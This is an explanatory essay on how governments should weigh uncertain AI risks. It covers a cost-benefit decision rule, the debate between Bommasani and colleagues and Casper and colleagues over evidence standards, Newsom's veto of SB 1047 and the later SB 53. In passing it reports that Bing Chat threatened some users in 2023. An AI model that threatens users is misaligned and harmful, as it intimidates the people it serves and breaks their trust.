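Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped cast doubt on the dangers of smoking before breaking with the company. Green wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay", and that political action should be based on what is reasonable in the circumstances.

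### A simple decision rule

One way to work out what is reasonable is to act when

probability of harm × size of harm × share of harm averted > cost of acting

Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the measure divided by the damage it would prevent if the harm occurred. Suppose the harm would cause £100 million of damage, and a measure costing £1 million would prevent half of it. The threshold is 1 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 2%. The measure is therefore worth its cost at any probability above 2%, even if the harm probably won't happen.

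| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| A measure that costs ten times as much | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| A cheap measure that misses most of the danger | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A study doesn't settle the first decision if its results are consistent with both a 1% and a 5% probability of harm, because the threshold for acting lies between them. Suppose researchers look at 20 school districts that already use a certain tutor and find serious harm in none. They would get this result 82% of the time if the true probability of harm were 1% per district, and 36% of the time if it were 5%. Two officials could read the study correctly and still decide differently. One who had thought the two figures equally likely should now put the average probability at 2.2%, and act. Another who had been 70% sure of the lower figure should now put it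 at 1.6%, and not act.

The rule also shows what better evidence is worth. Before the study, the first official's average probability was 3%, so acting was worth 0.5 (3% × 100 × 0.5, minus the cost of 1). If the official knew the true probability, they would act at 5%, where acting is worth 1.5, and do nothing at 1%, for an average of 0.75. Knowing the true probability is therefore worth 0.25, and a study that costs more than that isn't worth commissioning for this decision.

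This assumes that the official loses nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that certain knowledge will arrive in a year, and that some choices are irreversible:

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act now, with a measure that nobody can undo | 0.5 |
| Act now, and cancel after spending 0.2 if the probability turns out to be 1% | 0.65 |
| Wait, when there will still be time to avert the harm | 0.75 |
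| Wait, when it will be too late | 0 |

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so a government that waits to see what an open model does may be unable to undo the harm. That is a reason to act at a lower probability of harm. A ban that permanently drives a line of research out of a country also does lasting damage, which is a reason to require a higher probability before imposing one. An expiry date makes a measure easier to justify, provided that legislators would actually let it lapse.

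### Probabilities without past data

The rule needs a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that anyone has a usable one for the most extreme harms. They describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small ones, but there is no such theory of technology and government. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with good forecasting records. With a threshold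 of 2%, the two groups would make opposite decisions.

Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts by one common scoring method and about a trillion by another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every rare danger without anyone being able to tell.

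The rule also breaks down when the harm is enormous. If the harm is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.0002%, which is too small for any study to measure, and almost any policy passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. They also argue that a government should be able to explain to people why it is restricting their freedom, so the burden of evidence is "asymmetric" and falls on those who want the restriction.

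These are good reasons not to quote 3% as if somebody had measured it, but weaker reasons for doing nothing, because a government that rejects the measure in the example is in effect assuming that the probability is below 2%. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. It is easier to accept their practical advice that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better security for hospital computers would be one such policy, since criminals attack hospitals with or without AI.

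### The veto of SB 1047

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes that had not yet happened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required them to be able to turn off models under their control. Several members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

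In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that any California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Newsom's specific objections had little to do with how likely a catastrophe was. The bill selected models by the cost and amount of computing needed to build them, and he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. If the bill missed most of the dangerous models, it would avert a smaller share of the harm, and the threshold in the decision rule might be 10% instead of 2%. He also objected to what is, in the decision rule, a cost: the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. Stronger evidence that catastrophe was likely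 would have made both objections less important without answering either.

The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the safeguards the bill required mostly amounted to having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

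### The argument for a high bar

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers had published a short statement about how governments should use evidence. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Scientists still understand little about the risks of AI and how to reduce them.
2. Major legislation without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good.
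3. If governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risk should therefore meet "a high evidentiary standard".
4. In the meantime, governments should fund research on marginal risk, increase transparency and build systems for early warning.
5. Researchers and officials should agree in advance on a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to responses.

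The third step fits the decision rule, since a measure that costs ten times as much needs ten times the probability. But this holds only if the size of the harm stays the same. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, the expensive measure would again be worthwhile at a probability of 2%. The second step also applies to inaction, which may do more harm than good.

The fifth step is the most useful, because people who disagree about whether a finding will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. For example, a sceptic and a pessimist might both agree that developers should add certain safeguards if a laboratory trial shows that a model doubles novices' success at a dangerous task.

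The statement doesn't define "highly committal" or say who would judge whether evidence meets the standard. Medicine has formal systems for grading evidence, but Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, finds that AI scientists have no established process for reaching a consensus for policymakers. He proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, should organise one, modelled on the UN's climate panel. He acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on industry funding, but thinks it could manage the conflict of interest.

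### The argument for producing evidence first

Casper and colleagues reply that a high bar can prevent governments from getting the evidence that would clear it. Their argument also has five steps:

1. The existing evidence is skewed, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and disasters that haven't happened leave no record.
2. A high bar therefore doesn't treat all risks equally. It systematically neglects those that are hidden, hard to measure or new.
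3. Companies have reasons not to produce the missing evidence.
4. Some rules are substantive, meaning that they limit what developers can do with their AI systems. Others concern process, meaning how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process.
5. Ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to pass process rules now.

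They cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in February 2023, as an example of selective disclosure. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. For the third step, they cite legal advice that companies should avoid putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could show the documents to a jury.

One example of relying on precedent is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. This record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings, but it was weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

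The first step is well supported, but the skew doesn't always hide risk. Databases built from news reports over-represent dramatic failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who forecast AI catastrophes often joined the field because they were already worried. A skewed record is a good reason to collect better evidence, but not to assume the danger is greater than it looks.

Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers asking for the high bar had ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and Databricks, and that the statement didn't disclose those ties. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers should have had this information, though it doesn't make any of the five steps false. The criticism of the statement's milestones for researchers and policymakers is more substantial.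 One milestone is a taxonomy of risks, which arguably existed already, so a government could keep citing the milestones as unfinished work and never act.

### Where the two sides agree

The two groups want many of the same things. The 2024 statement supports more transparency about advanced models, reports of harm after release, and possibly a registry of capable models. Most of its authors developed the argument in a 2025 article in *Science*, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* introduces. There they also ask governments to require companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. They want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, because getting around a model's safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of service. They also acknowledge that the tobacco industry used inconclusive studies to delay regulation.

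Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process rules, including registration, outside risk assessments, public documentation with sensitive parts removed, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

### Where they part

Casper and colleagues and the 2024 statement disagree about how burdensome duties such as registration and disclosure are. Casper and colleagues call the cost of a misdirected registration rule "practically negligible", since it would only make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. They add that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most burdensome duties, such as risk assessments. The 2024 statement is more cautious. It calls for research on how much disclosure is worth the overhead, and says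 there is "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds that decide which models a rule covers. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

A low cost isn't enough to justify a reporting duty. Suppose a reporting rule costs 0.02 and by itself averts only 1% of a harm of 100. Its threshold is 0.02 ÷ (100 × 0.01), or 2%, the same as for the measure that costs 1. The case for reporting rests on the information it provides. Certainty was worth 0.25 in the earlier example, so a rule with a one-in-ten chance of settling the question in time is worth about 0.025, slightly more than it costs. If the rule cost 0.05, the information would not justify it. The dispute therefore depends on what reporting costs and how often reports would change a decision, and neither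 group gives figures for these.

SB 1047 shows that process rules can be hard to distinguish from highly committal ones. A duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan sounds like process, but legal liability and the ability to shut a model down could affect what a company is willing to build, so an opponent could fairly call the bill highly committal. Companies may also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

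When evidence is lacking, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Under that rule, a company benefits from publishing nothing. The opposite rule, that a developer must prove a model safe before release, would block almost every release, because nobody can prove that a product with no fixed use will never cause harm. A more workable division would have each side provide the evidence it can best supply. Developers would have to show what their models can do and what went wrong in use, and a government that wanted to ban something would have to show that the ban's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

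### What California took from each

After the veto, Newsom said he would work with Fei-Fei Li, one of the 17 researchers, and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). That work led to the California report of June 2025, of which Bommasani was also a lead writer.

In that report, Bommasani and colleagues quote the evidence dilemma from the first *International AI Safety Report* and keep the emphasis on marginal risk. But besides harms that have already happened, they accept evidence such as simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They point out that we can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. Like Casper and colleagues, they also call for policies that generate evidence, including protection for whistleblowers. They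 suggest that computing thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a simple first filter for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

The historical cases mostly support early action. In 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of control and infected 5–10% of computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but by then the weaknesses were part of the network's design and expensive to remove. Tobacco companies publicly disputed the link between smoking and disease that their own research had confirmed. In 1968, a study for the American oil industry's trade association linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, but the industry went on to stress uncertainty in public.

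All three warnings turned out to be right, so these cases alone can't show how often early warnings deserve action. The researchers would also have needed to study technologies whose predicted harms never occurred. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies have been more open than tobacco or oil companies were, and the report says it doesn't assume that their motives are the same.

The report also describes how the evidence changed after the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. That test measured capability, and o3 was among the models that produced no clear uplift on the main measure of Active Site's laboratory trial. The virology result is a good reason to require more testing and reporting, but it would be weak evidence for a ban.

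California's later law, SB 53, follows this pattern. It imposes duties to publish and report, which both groups of researchers had wanted in some form. New York's law is similar, and Illinois's audits resemble the outside assessments on Casper and colleagues' list. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that generate evidence, but that it is too early to know how useful these will be.

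None of the three state laws includes the blueprint that the 2024 statement asked for. If a developer reported that its new model made novices three times as likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task, what happened next under SB 53 would depend mainly on the developer's own framework. Bengio and colleagues find no established way for anyone else to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.
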